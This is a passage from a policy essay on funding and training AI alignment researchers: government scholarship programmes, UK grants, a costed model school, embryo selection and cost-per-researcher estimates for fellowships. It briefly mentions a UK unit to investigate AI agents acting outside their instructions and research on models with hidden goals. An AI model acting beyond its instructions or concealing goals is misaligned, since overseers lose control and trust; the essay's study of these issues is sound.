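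Most graduates take government jobs. The placement rate was well over 90% in the early years, and an NSF official told a House committee that the rate for the classes of 2013 and 2014 was close to the programme's goal of 100%. Selection explains some of this, as it does at MATS, because universities chose students partly for their wish to work for the government.

Information on how long graduates stay is much poorer. *Cybersecurity Workforce*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that NSF and the government's personnel office fully met 13 of 19 legal requirements and partly met the other six. The law requires graduates to document their employment every year, but they did so only at the start and end of their service. It also requires NSF to report how long they stay in their posts. GAO notes that the personnel office tries to find this out by surveying them. People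 who have left government are probably less likely to answer, so the survey will tend to overstate retention. After more than twenty years and $621 million, there seems to be no reliable public figure for how many recipients stay once their obligation ends.

The obligation also depends on the government having jobs to offer. Black Engineer's *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent* (2026), citing the Pew Research Center, reports that 116,912 people joined the federal government in 2025, 55.6% fewer than in the previous year, while 348,219 left. A student who accepted a scholarship in 2023 could have graduated into that market with a duty to find a government job. Early CyberCorps agreements released students if no federal post was available. Any new programme should include the same term, because otherwise students bear the risk of a job shortage that only the government controls.

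Congress has argued over which jobs should count. *Senate Report 115-263* describes a bill that would let graduates work for some non-profit bodies connected to state, local and tribal governments but would prioritise placing at least 80% in federal agencies. *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that the people who run the programme at universities wanted NSF to judge it by more than federal placement. They also wanted places for more PhD students and shorter waits for security clearances.

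### What governments fund now

No government appears to have opened or funded a school devoted to alignment by December 2026. Several pay for something close to it.

SAINTS, at the University of York, is a publicly funded doctoral training centre in AI safety. It studies how to show that autonomous systems such as vehicles and medical devices are safe throughout their working lives. It is one of twelve AI centres for which Britain's national research funder, UKRI, announced £117 million in 2023. SAINTS took its first PhD students in 2024 and plans to train about 60 over five intakes, from law and philosophy as well as computing. An average share of the £117 million would be £9.75 million, or about £160,000 per student. Only part of the centre's research concerns alignment, and its students are more likely to examine whether a hospital can trust a diagnostic system than whether a language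 model has hidden goals.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has extended its CyberCorps scholarship programme to AI. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026) lists 14 universities that received the first awards in July. Scholarship students must work in government for at least as long as their scholarships last. Much of the training is about using AI to defend computer networks, but NSF's *NSF announces first awards to advance AI and cybersecurity education* (2026) also mentions building AI systems that can withstand attack. Those skills overlap with robustness and red-teaming, where academic safety research is already fairly strong.

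Most public money specifically for alignment pays for research. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant is about £450,000.

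The UK government's *The Alignment Project* invited people "just beginning to explore" alignment as well as specialists. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, which gave outsiders some of the guidance that fellows get from mentors. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists and neuroscientists at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable. Established scientists like these already have laboratories and students, so research funding can enlarge the field quickly, without waiting for anyone to finish a degree.

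The more than 800 applications are also some evidence that the supply of researchers responds to funding. We can't tell how many of the rejected projects were good, but the institute invited 101 applicants to submit full applications and funded 59% of those. The limit at the last stage seems about equally likely to have been money or quality, and a second round would have shown which. The institute at first said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. Anyone who left another subject because of the first announcement will have to look for other funding when the grant ends.

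The government announced much larger sums on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the AI Security Institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The package also includes a new laboratory, which will work on biological threats rather than alignment. The laboratory will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget that followed confirmed the £120 million and added £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions.

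The October package includes £18 million for a chip design academy, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Britain is evidently willing to fund a specialist school when it thinks a technical skill is scarce, though so far the skill it has chosen is chip design.

| Programme | Public or mixed funding | What the money mainly buys | Closeness to alignment |
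|---|---|---|---|
| SAINTS | About £10m, if it got an average share | Doctoral training | Partial |
| CyberAICorps | Awards to 14 universities | Scholarships and courses | Partial |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Research grants | Direct |
| AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120m extra | Staff, testing and research | Partly direct |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m, plus company credits | Research | Slight |
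| Chip design academy | £18m | Training | None |

### What others have asked governments to fund

The proposals for larger programmes also lean towards research. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) called for secure government data centres where companies would have to train their riskiest models. Other centres would mainly serve as "a jobs program for mechanistic interpretability research", open to outside scientists. The paper assumed that people would come if they had models to study and the computers to do it, which seems reasonable for interpretability.

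Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, proposed a Global Alignment Fund. He put present spending on alignment at no more than $400 million a year worldwide, and calculated that it would rise almost tenfold if eleven countries with AI safety institutes gave 1% of their governments' research budgets. That would be close to $4 billion a year, or about $3.6 million for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the whole AI safety field, which is more than the existing field could use well. Goolsbee's argument applies fully to a tenfold rise in one year, even if e is 3. A fund of this size would have to pay for computing power, outsiders and training before it could pay for much more alignment research.

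*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments pay for people to study neglected areas of AI reliability and security, give scholarships and research grants to AI students, and make it easier for foreign experts to work in the United States. These suggestions are the researchers' own. They invited 515 specialists to rate 105 research areas, and 53 did so, but the survey didn't ask them to compare scholarships with other spending. The closest result is that five of the 31 people who favoured work on dangerous capabilities wrote in their free-form answers that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle, which is an argument for salaries at least as much as for scholarships.

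### A model national school

If a British government decided to build a school anyway, it would make sense to admit graduates in mathematics, computing, physics or similar subjects, so that the school didn't have to teach what universities already teach. Selective state schools for mathematics could supply some of these graduates much later. The numbers in this sketch are invented, except those from existing programmes.

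The school admits 100 students a year to a two-year programme, and 90 of them finish. In the first year, students learn machine learning, statistics, experimental design and security from material much like ARENA's, but with time for longer projects. In the second year, each student joins a research group at a university, a charity or the AI Security Institute and works under a mentor there.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
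|---|---|---|
| Stipends | 200 students at £25,000 | £5.0m |
| Teachers | 25 at £110,000, including overheads | £2.75m |
| Mentors | £20,000 to the employers of 50 part-time mentors | £1.0m |
| Research managers and administrators | 20 at £70,000 | £1.4m |
| Computing | £10,000 per student | £2.0m |
| Rent and everything else | | £1.85m |
| Total | | £14.0m |

This is about £156,000 per graduate, close to the rough figure for SAINTS. *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, from the British science ministry (DSIT), describes higher funding of about £200,000 per doctoral student at two general AI laboratories. The 50 mentors would be harder to find than the £1 million. That is half as many mentors as MATS had in summer 2026, and each would take two students for a year rather than one for a few months.

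Graduates would owe two years of work on AI safety in government, a university or a charity. As in CyberCorps, they would have to start within 18 months and finish within five years. Anyone who broke the agreement would repay their training costs in proportion to the time they still owed. Graduates who couldn't find a qualifying job would owe nothing.

If 90 graduates a year each serve for two years, the field would need 180 posts for them at any one time. The AI Security Institute has recruited just over 100 technical staff in total. At £100,000 a year each, these posts would cost £18 million a year, more than the school. The school and the posts together would therefore cost about £32 million a year. The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute would pay for less than four years of this.

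The school could also measure its own effect, which existing programmes haven't done. Each year it could admit the best 60 applicants outright and fill the last 40 places by lottery from the next 80. After a little over six years, it would have about 250 lottery winners and 250 losers of equal promise, which is about enough to detect whether the school had raised the share working in safety jobs from 15% to 25%. The lottery would cost almost nothing, and its results would give a later government a good reason to enlarge the school or close it.

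### Would the school do what its founders wanted?

A ministry that pays for a school will want numbers to show that it works, and the staff will learn to produce them. If the ministry counts jobs, the school will favour applicants who are easy to place. If it counts papers, students will choose problems that give quick results, as Wentworth complains they already do. Romer's public exams would have the same weakness if funding depended on them. Even a ranking by experts could mislead. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked evaluations near the top and theory near the bottom, but it defined a tractable area as one where $10 million would bring clear progress within two years, before the school would have produced any graduates. The top-ranked area's perfect score for importance also came from just three people.

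An exam is fine for the first year, because a student either can or can't find the error in a training run. In the second year, the school could ask outside researchers with opposing views to judge each project. It could also tie its budget to the lottery results instead of the job count, though ministers would have to wait six years for those results and few would want to.

Political control is a more serious danger, and it has happened before. The 1958 act barred federal officials from directing what schools and universities taught, but it also made students sign a statement that they didn't believe in or support any organisation that wanted to overthrow the government by force. Harvard and Yale left the loan programme over this in 1959, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962. More recently, the Trump administration asked applicants for federal jobs how they would advance the president's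 agenda. A judge paused its use of the question in September 2026 (Bracken, 2026, *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications*). Students who owe service to the government can't easily avoid such a question by working elsewhere.

Governments can also change a programme's priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible insisted in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the institute's work wouldn't change. Alignment did not suffer in this case, as the Alignment Project started five months later, but a different minister could have dropped it. A school would be safer as an independent charity with a ten-year grant. A recent model is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government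 is setting up as an independent non-profit body. Allowing graduates to serve outside government matters even more, because they could then work elsewhere if the government dropped alignment.

Nationality rules would shrink the pool of applicants. CyberCorps is open only to American citizens and permanent residents, and its graduates wait for clearances before they can start many jobs. The Alignment Project, which has no such rule, received applications from 42 countries. Excluding most of the world before the entrance test would risk losing some of the best researchers, in a field where a few people may matter much more than the rest. Secrecy would also do harm, because students who work on classified systems can't publish, discuss their results with most other researchers or show them to a future employer.

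Supporters of a security-focused school can reply that some of the most useful work needs secret information, such as how a hostile state might steal a model. That justifies reserving perhaps ten of the hundred places for citizens who will apply for clearance, and training them on a separate site. The other ninety students don't need secret information, because most alignment research uses published methods and models that anyone can download.

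The most likely problem is that graduates will leave for AI companies. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, so a company could repay a graduate's entire £156,000 for about what a fellow is paid in a year. A larger penalty would keep more people in their posts, but it would also put off the applicants with the best alternatives. Some governments accept the loss from the start. For example, engineers who finish the US Tech Force, a two-year federal programme, may go on to full-time jobs with its partner companies.

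This is a loss if the graduate joins a capabilities team, where she makes the problem the school was set up to solve slightly worse at public expense. On a company's safety team, she does the work she was trained for, with access to models that no university has. The agreement could therefore depend on the work rather than the employer. A company could hire a graduate into a safety team during her two years of service if it refunded the cost of her training, and the school could use the refund to train someone else. An outside panel would have to check what she did there, since a company can call almost any improvement in its models a safety project. After the two years, the agreement could not stop her from moving to another team.

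## Specialised education from childhood and genetic enhancement

A national school like the one sketched above would admit people in their early twenties, after parents and universities had done most of the teaching. Kross also suggested genetic engineering and focused training from a young age. Few other people in alignment have argued for childhood training, and the evidence on it comes mostly from chess, music and mathematics. Genetic enhancement has prominent defenders, including Yudkowsky, and at least one AI safety funder supports research on it.

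### Practice, tutoring and early talent

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, decided before he had children to raise them to be geniuses. He and his wife Klára taught their three daughters at home and started each on chess at about four or five. Susan became a grandmaster and women's world champion. Judit became a grandmaster at fifteen, the youngest ever at the time, and later reached eighth in the world. Sofia became an international master, one rank below grandmaster.

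The Polgárs had no comparison group. Both parents were teachers, the sisters shared genes as well as a home, and we know about the family because the plan worked. The sisters also reached different levels after a very similar education, so training probably wasn't the only cause of their success. A Dutch chess patron reportedly offered to fund a second attempt with adopted boys, but Klára talked her husband out of it.

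Chess has fixed rules and gives a clear result within hours, which makes it unusually suitable for practice. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of deliberate practice, meaning practice designed to improve performance. Such practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professional work. K. Anders Ericsson, who had developed the idea, objected that many of the studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. His reanalysis put the average share explained at 29%, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. Macnamara's team had few studies of professional work, so the estimate of less than 1% is rough. But practice mattered most for predictable tasks, and alignment research is unpredictable.

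Tutoring looks more promising, though less so than its most famous result suggests. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored pupil did better than 98% of pupils in an ordinary class, a difference of two standard deviations. His evidence came from two doctoral students' experiments, which lasted only a few weeks and combined tutoring with frequent tests and corrections. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors. A 2020 review of 96 randomised trials by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found an effect of 0.37, which would move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. Matthew Kraft and colleagues later found that the effects of large programmes on standardised tests were a third to a half of the average across all trials. These experiments measured performance in school subjects and did not test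 whether tutored children later had better ideas.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, followed children who were already exceptional. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the mathematics section of the SAT, an exam for American university applicants, and the study has since tracked more than 5,000 people. Of 320 who scored in roughly the top 1 in 10,000, 44% had doctorates by age 38. Of 259 equally able children from a separate talent search at Duke University, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents by age 40.

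A test at age twelve can evidently identify many future scientists, but not which of them will want to work on alignment. If a tenth of the people with doctorates in the Duke group had chosen alignment, a search that found 1,000 such children would eventually have produced 37 researchers.

The Johns Hopkins study also found that pupils who skipped a school year were about 60% more likely than similar pupils who didn't to earn a doctorate or a patent. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning them at random, so the pupils who skipped may already have been more ambitious. Even so, letting bored twelve-year-olds take harder classes costs little and doesn't commit them to a career.

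### The Soviet mathematics schools

The Soviet Union came closest to a state school system for future researchers. In 1963 it opened boarding schools for physics and mathematics, attached to universities in Novosibirsk, Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev. The Novosibirsk school chose pupils through a competition that began with problems sent by post and ended with a summer school, so children from remote Siberian towns could get in. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov taught at the Moscow school, where he also played the pupils classical music and took them hiking. Pupils usually enrolled at about fifteen and stayed for their last two or three years of school.

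The schools had some remarkable pupils, such as Yuri Matiyasevich, who spent time at Kolmogorov's school and completed the solution to a famous problem in number theory at 22. But the competition had already identified exceptional children, and many of them would have studied mathematics anyway.

*The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) compared applicants just above and just below the entrance cut-offs at selective schools in Boston and New York, and found that attending one made little difference to pupils' later test scores. The Soviet schools each stood beside a university with plenty of working mathematicians, so pupils had regular contact with them, a benefit those tests wouldn't capture. An alignment boarding school would have to recruit its teachers from a much smaller group, and most of what a fifteen-year-old needs to learn is ordinary mathematics and programming.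 A government could instead add an optional alignment course to schools that already teach those subjects well.

### Camps and fellowships for teenagers

Safety funders have supported projects much smaller than a boarding school. SPARC, a free summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, began in 2012 with help from CFAR and later received grants from Open Philanthropy. It teaches probability, decision-making and other subjects that interest its instructors. ESPR, a European camp, is similar. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund granted $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad medallists copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which teaches some of the same ideas as the Sequences.

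The Atlas Fellowship was more ambitious. In 2022, with money from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, it offered about 100 secondary-school students a $50,000 scholarship each and a summer programme in California. It ran again in 2023 with smaller scholarships and then stopped. Akash named it as one of the models for a global talent search.

Unlike graduate fellowships, these programmes can reach people before they choose a degree. Their effect is hard to judge because they select talented teenagers who might do well anyway, and nobody seems to have published a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Fifteen-year-olds are probably easier to influence than adults, so the concern that CFAR's instructors steered participants towards their own conclusions applies more strongly here. A camp can reduce this risk by teaching mathematics and reasoning for their own sake and treating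 AI as one subject among several.

### How embryo selection works

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and usually transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants associated with a trait to get a polygenic score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without altering its DNA.

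The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. Let v be the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Embryos from the same parents differ by only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people do, so

expected gain = k × 15 × √(v/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and k is how many standard deviations above average the best of several random draws tends to be. The value of k is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

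Estimates of the gain differ mostly because they use different values of v. The best-known early estimate is in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which Carl Shulman worked on as a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Their estimate assumes that genetic differences between embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that a score could capture all of them, which amounts to a v of 50%. The essayist Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses a ceiling of about 33% for the kind of genetic data then available.

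Later comparisons of siblings gave lower figures. The comparisons matter because a score can look accurate among strangers partly by picking up differences in family background, which don't help parents choose between embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that such comparisons put the ceiling at 14% and that an existing score reached 4.9%. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus Genomics claimed in September 2026 that its new score explains about 19% of the differences between siblings. The gains below come from the formula.

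| Basis | Variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score, early 2020s | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Ceiling from sibling studies | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Gwern's upper bound | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, close to the first row. They also tested the method on 28 large families with adult children, using height, which genetic scores predict better than IQ. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and shorter than the family average in five.

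Nucleus's 19% is above the supposed ceiling of 14%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards because the underlying test, which has 13 verbal and numerical questions and a two-minute limit, is unreliable. The company also advertised a gain of 14 points, which is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that.

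Many couples get fewer than ten healthy embryos, and each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain. With a v of 19%, choosing the best of 1,000 would gain about 15 points, only twice as much as choosing the best of ten.

### The state of the technology in 2026

Several American companies sell embryo scores. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one, Herasight, which predicts IQ as well as disease risks. A customer of another, Nucleus, paid about $10,000, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Nucleus started scoring embryos only in 2025, so no child chosen with its tests is old enough to show whether the predictions work.

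In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could identify the most intelligent embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that doctors shouldn't use polygenic screening yet. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that scientists are divided.

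Suppose 10,000 couples whose children would be expected to have average IQs each chose the best of ten embryos, raising their child's expected IQ by seven points. The number of their children with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 14 to about 57. The tests alone would cost $100 million at the price above, and most of the 43 additional high scorers would presumably choose careers outside alignment.

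Iterated embryo selection could produce much larger gains. A laboratory would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again. Several generations of selection could then happen before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add as many as 65 IQ points. The main obstacle is producing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Nobody knows whether genetic scores would still predict intelligence that far outside the normal range.

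### Would more intelligent people solve alignment?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), a former MIRI researcher who now works on increasing human intelligence, makes the most detailed case that doing so would reduce the danger from AI. His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) first cites Yudkowsky's support for the idea and then applies a "reversal test". He argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so an increase would probably help. He acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

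He also argues that building safe AI requires more understanding than building dangerous AI, just as a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards, while anyone can cut a patient with a knife. People who are only trying to build something powerful can learn from their failures, but a failure of alignment in a sufficiently powerful system might kill everyone. Alignment researchers would therefore have to get the theory right in advance, and he believes they lack the necessary ideas.

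Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a real method for making gold from one that only seemed convincing. They argue that people somewhat more able than Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and know when they really had a solution. They consider this a better prospect than asking AI systems to solve alignment, because humans already have human motives. But they acknowledge that the plan is very uncertain, and say it could work only if governments first stopped the race to build superintelligence.

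These proposals assume that original ideas are the field's main shortage. Most employers report a greater need for people who can work independently or manage. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen would probably answer, much as Wentworth does, that those employers are working on the wrong problems. People who find current research promising have much less reason to want genetic enhancement.

Benson-Tilsen also gives some of the best arguments against his own position. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he suggests that a general rise in intelligence might speed up capabilities research more than alignment. Capabilities researchers can divide their work among many people, test ideas quickly and combine the ones that succeed. They would therefore benefit from many fairly intelligent newcomers, while alignment might benefit only from a few extraordinary ones. The salaries that attract people to AI companies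 now could also attract these newcomers.

The embryo tests on sale offer much less than the gains of 30 to 50 points he is mainly interested in, which he thinks genetic methods are the most likely way to get. He doubts that editing the genes in adult brains would do much, partly because the most important periods of brain development would be over. That is a problem for people who favour enhancing only adults. In a reply under the second essay, he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within five or ten years, not counting the time the children would need to grow up.

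Actual funding is far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for research on human self-enhancement, with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen, one of the grant recommenders, asks for work on stem cells, chromosomes and statistical genetics, as well as misuse and fair access.

### Objections and replies

Neither a four-year-old nor an embryo can consent to being trained or chosen for alignment research. Defenders can reply that parents already choose their children's schools, languages and religion, and that embryo selection doesn't change the child who is born, because that child would otherwise not have existed. These replies are reasonable when parents are trying to do what is best for their child, but much weaker when a government or a movement wants the child for its own purpose. Benson-Tilsen himself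 worries that some parents would enlist enhanced children in their causes. A programme could leave the children free to choose their careers, but it would then produce fewer alignment researchers for the same money.

Early specialisation may also leave children with few friends and no alternative if they leave the field. The Polgár sisters have generally spoken well of their childhood, but prodigies who were unhappy and quit attract less attention. The Johns Hopkins study provides better evidence. It followed more than 1,600 people to about age 50 and found no sign that moving through school faster had harmed their well-being. Those children studied several subjects and mostly went on to ordinary universities, so the result supports faster schooling for able children but not an upbringing devoted to one profession.

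Inequality is a more immediate problem for genetic enhancement, since IVF and testing are expensive. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns of a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots, and notes that the scores work less well for people without European ancestry. Public funding could remove the cost barrier, but improving the scores for other groups requires genetic data from many more populations. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement should be open to everyone once the expensive early stages are over. Universal access would be fairer, but it would also help future capabilities researchers.

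The last objection is that high test scores don't guarantee research insight. Even within the top 1% of the Johns Hopkins group, those with higher mathematics scores at thirteen later earned more doctorates and patents. But a patent doesn't require a new way of understanding a problem, and Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment depends unusually heavily on patience, humility, security mindset and other traits less closely tied to IQ.

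One commenter on his second essay observed that millions of people probably have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. The estimates in that discussion came from AI models and ranged from about 1 million to 11 million. Even the lowest is around 900 times McAleese's count of the AI safety field. If people at that level would be useful, persuading one in a thousand of them to switch careers would nearly double the field without genetic enhancement. Benson-Tilsen's case therefore depends on alignment needing people more able than almost anyone alive, and on those people wanting to work on it.

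## What one additional researcher costs

Persuading a mathematician to change careers, training a graduate and selecting an embryo are very different projects, but a funder can compare them by what each costs per researcher added. For a training programme, that is the cost per participant divided by the rise the programme causes in the chance that a participant works in alignment:

cost per additional researcher = c / (p₁ − p₀)

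Here c is the cost per participant, p₁ is the share of participants who go on to work in alignment, and p₀ is the share who would have done so without the programme.

In an appeal for donations for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd wrote that each additional fellow costs $40,800 and that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. Nobody has measured p₀, so the three values in the table are assumptions. The last column repeats the calculation with 75%, the figure MATS's homepage has listed since the appeal.

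| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost if 80% of fellows enter | Cost if 75% enter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $68,000 | $74,000 |
| 50% | $136,000 | $163,000 |
| 70% | $408,000 | $816,000 |

When most fellows would have entered the field anyway, small errors in the alumni figure greatly change the estimated cost of each additional researcher. If that share is 70%, for example, lowering the alumni figure by five points doubles the cost.

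The true costs are probably higher than these. MATS counts jobs in AI safety and security, a wider field than alignment. The $40,800 may also leave out the extension that most fellows go on to. If 75% of fellows continued for six months at the current stipend of $1,600 a week, the extension would add about $31,000 per fellow and raise the three costs in the middle column to about $120,000, $240,000 and $720,000.

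### What fellows would otherwise have done

MATS has asked fellows what they would have done without it. In a retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 50% might have done independent research, 46% might have studied alone and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Fellows could choose more than one answer. Thirteen of the 60 would probably have done research with a mentor anyway. One expected to do the same internship with the same mentor, but remotely and "in a much worse environment".

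The following winter's answers are easier to use. According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 24% of fellows would otherwise have done alignment research alone and 13% would have done it with a mentor, so at most 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter. That baseline gives a cost of about $95,000 per additional researcher.

The survey is weak evidence for that figure because its answers cover one winter, and the formula depends on where people would be years later. A fellow who would have spent the winter at a software company might have joined the field the next year. Another who planned to do research alone might have run out of savings and given up. People also overestimate their alternatives, and one fellow who mentioned a job at an AI company added that it might not have been realistic.

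In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the 2026 audit of 17 programmes, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment without help. An earlier survey put the share at 35%, but MATS still provided housing, meals and an office, and some of those alumni had savings or a job to go back to. Being able to go ten weeks without pay doesn't mean they could go two years. The survey answers did help MATS lower c by cutting the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 and using the money saved to take about 18 more people.

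### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as the audit recommends, would give a better estimate of p₀. Eighteen months after the decision, a researcher who doesn't know which applicants were admitted would check public profiles to see who works full-time on AI safety. Ability and motivation should change gradually as scores rise, so if the share in safety jobs jumps at the cut-off, the programme probably caused the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

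The method works only if scores can't reliably separate people near the cut-off, which seems to be true in alignment. The audit cites one senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale.

*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) used cut-offs in admission test scores at all 35 public universities in Texas to compare applicants who were barely admitted with applicants who were barely rejected. Those just above a typical cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to get a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more. Many rejected applicants presumably studied elsewhere, so the results compare a university with the next best option. A similar study of MATS would also compare it with the next best option, because some people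 it rejects go to another fellowship or apply again.

The 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 are a promising comparison group for the 126 who received offers. If none of the 63 later got in, the comparison could reliably detect differences of about 19 percentage points or more. It could distinguish an 80% entry rate from a 50% baseline, but not from a 70% baseline. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 290 people in each group, so programmes would have to combine several cohorts to find out whether an additional researcher costs $136,000 or $408,000. They would also need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

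Someone who works with ML4Good raised a deeper objection in the discussion under the audit. They said the camps exist mostly for the best three of about fifteen participants, but the comparison covers only the weakest people admitted and the strongest people rejected. The audit's author replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. For a funder deciding whether to add places, though, people near the cut-off are the right group to study. Kidd's $40,800 is likewise the cost of an additional place, not the average cost of all places.

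### Admission by lottery

A lottery among borderline applicants, like the one in the model national school, would give a clearer answer because those admitted and those rejected would differ only by chance.

Kidd opposed this for MATS in the same discussion. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thought the best ones wouldn't accept people picked at random. He also thought advanced AI might arrive within a few years, so a weaker cohort would waste mentors' time when it was most valuable. The results, he added, would take another 6 to 18 months to appear. The audit's author answered that a study of past applicants avoids these problems because it doesn't change who is admitted.

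A small change to the lottery would also answer the objection about mentors. Each mentor could name two applicants for the last place in a stream, and MATS would toss a coin only if the mentor had no preference. Mentors would never have to work with anyone they hadn't chosen. With 100 mentors, MATS would have 50 matched pairs from one cohort even if only half took part.

No alignment programme appears to have published either kind of study. BlueDot Impact looked up a few rejected applicants, and its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) concludes that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. This shows that some rejected applicants do well, but not how many. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

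The closest thing to an outside estimate is for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in small teams. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 participants and judged which of them would have succeeded without the camp. It estimated p₁ − p₀, the share of participants who became researchers because of the camp, at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. The survey's figure would be only 1.6% if none of the people who didn't respond became researchers because of the camp.

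One comment on Arb Research's assessment started from a cost of about $30,000 per new researcher, or $1,500 to $3,000 per participant if 5 to 10% of participants become researchers because of the programme. A cheap programme that changes few careers can therefore cost less per new researcher than an expensive one that changes many. But Arb Research relied on assessors' opinions of what people would have done otherwise, and different assessors could easily have halved or doubled the estimate.

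### Costs and benefits the formula leaves out

The simple formula ignores mentors' time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said time spent on one more fellow would have been taken from their own projects. Two hours a week for twelve weeks is 24 hours, or $6,000 if a senior researcher's hour is worth $250. Mentors recover some of this value, since fellows often do work the mentor wants done.

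Applicants' time is also easy to overlook. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* estimates that most applicants to one such programme need two to four hours to apply. At that acceptance rate, applicants spend 57 to 114 hours in total for every place filled.

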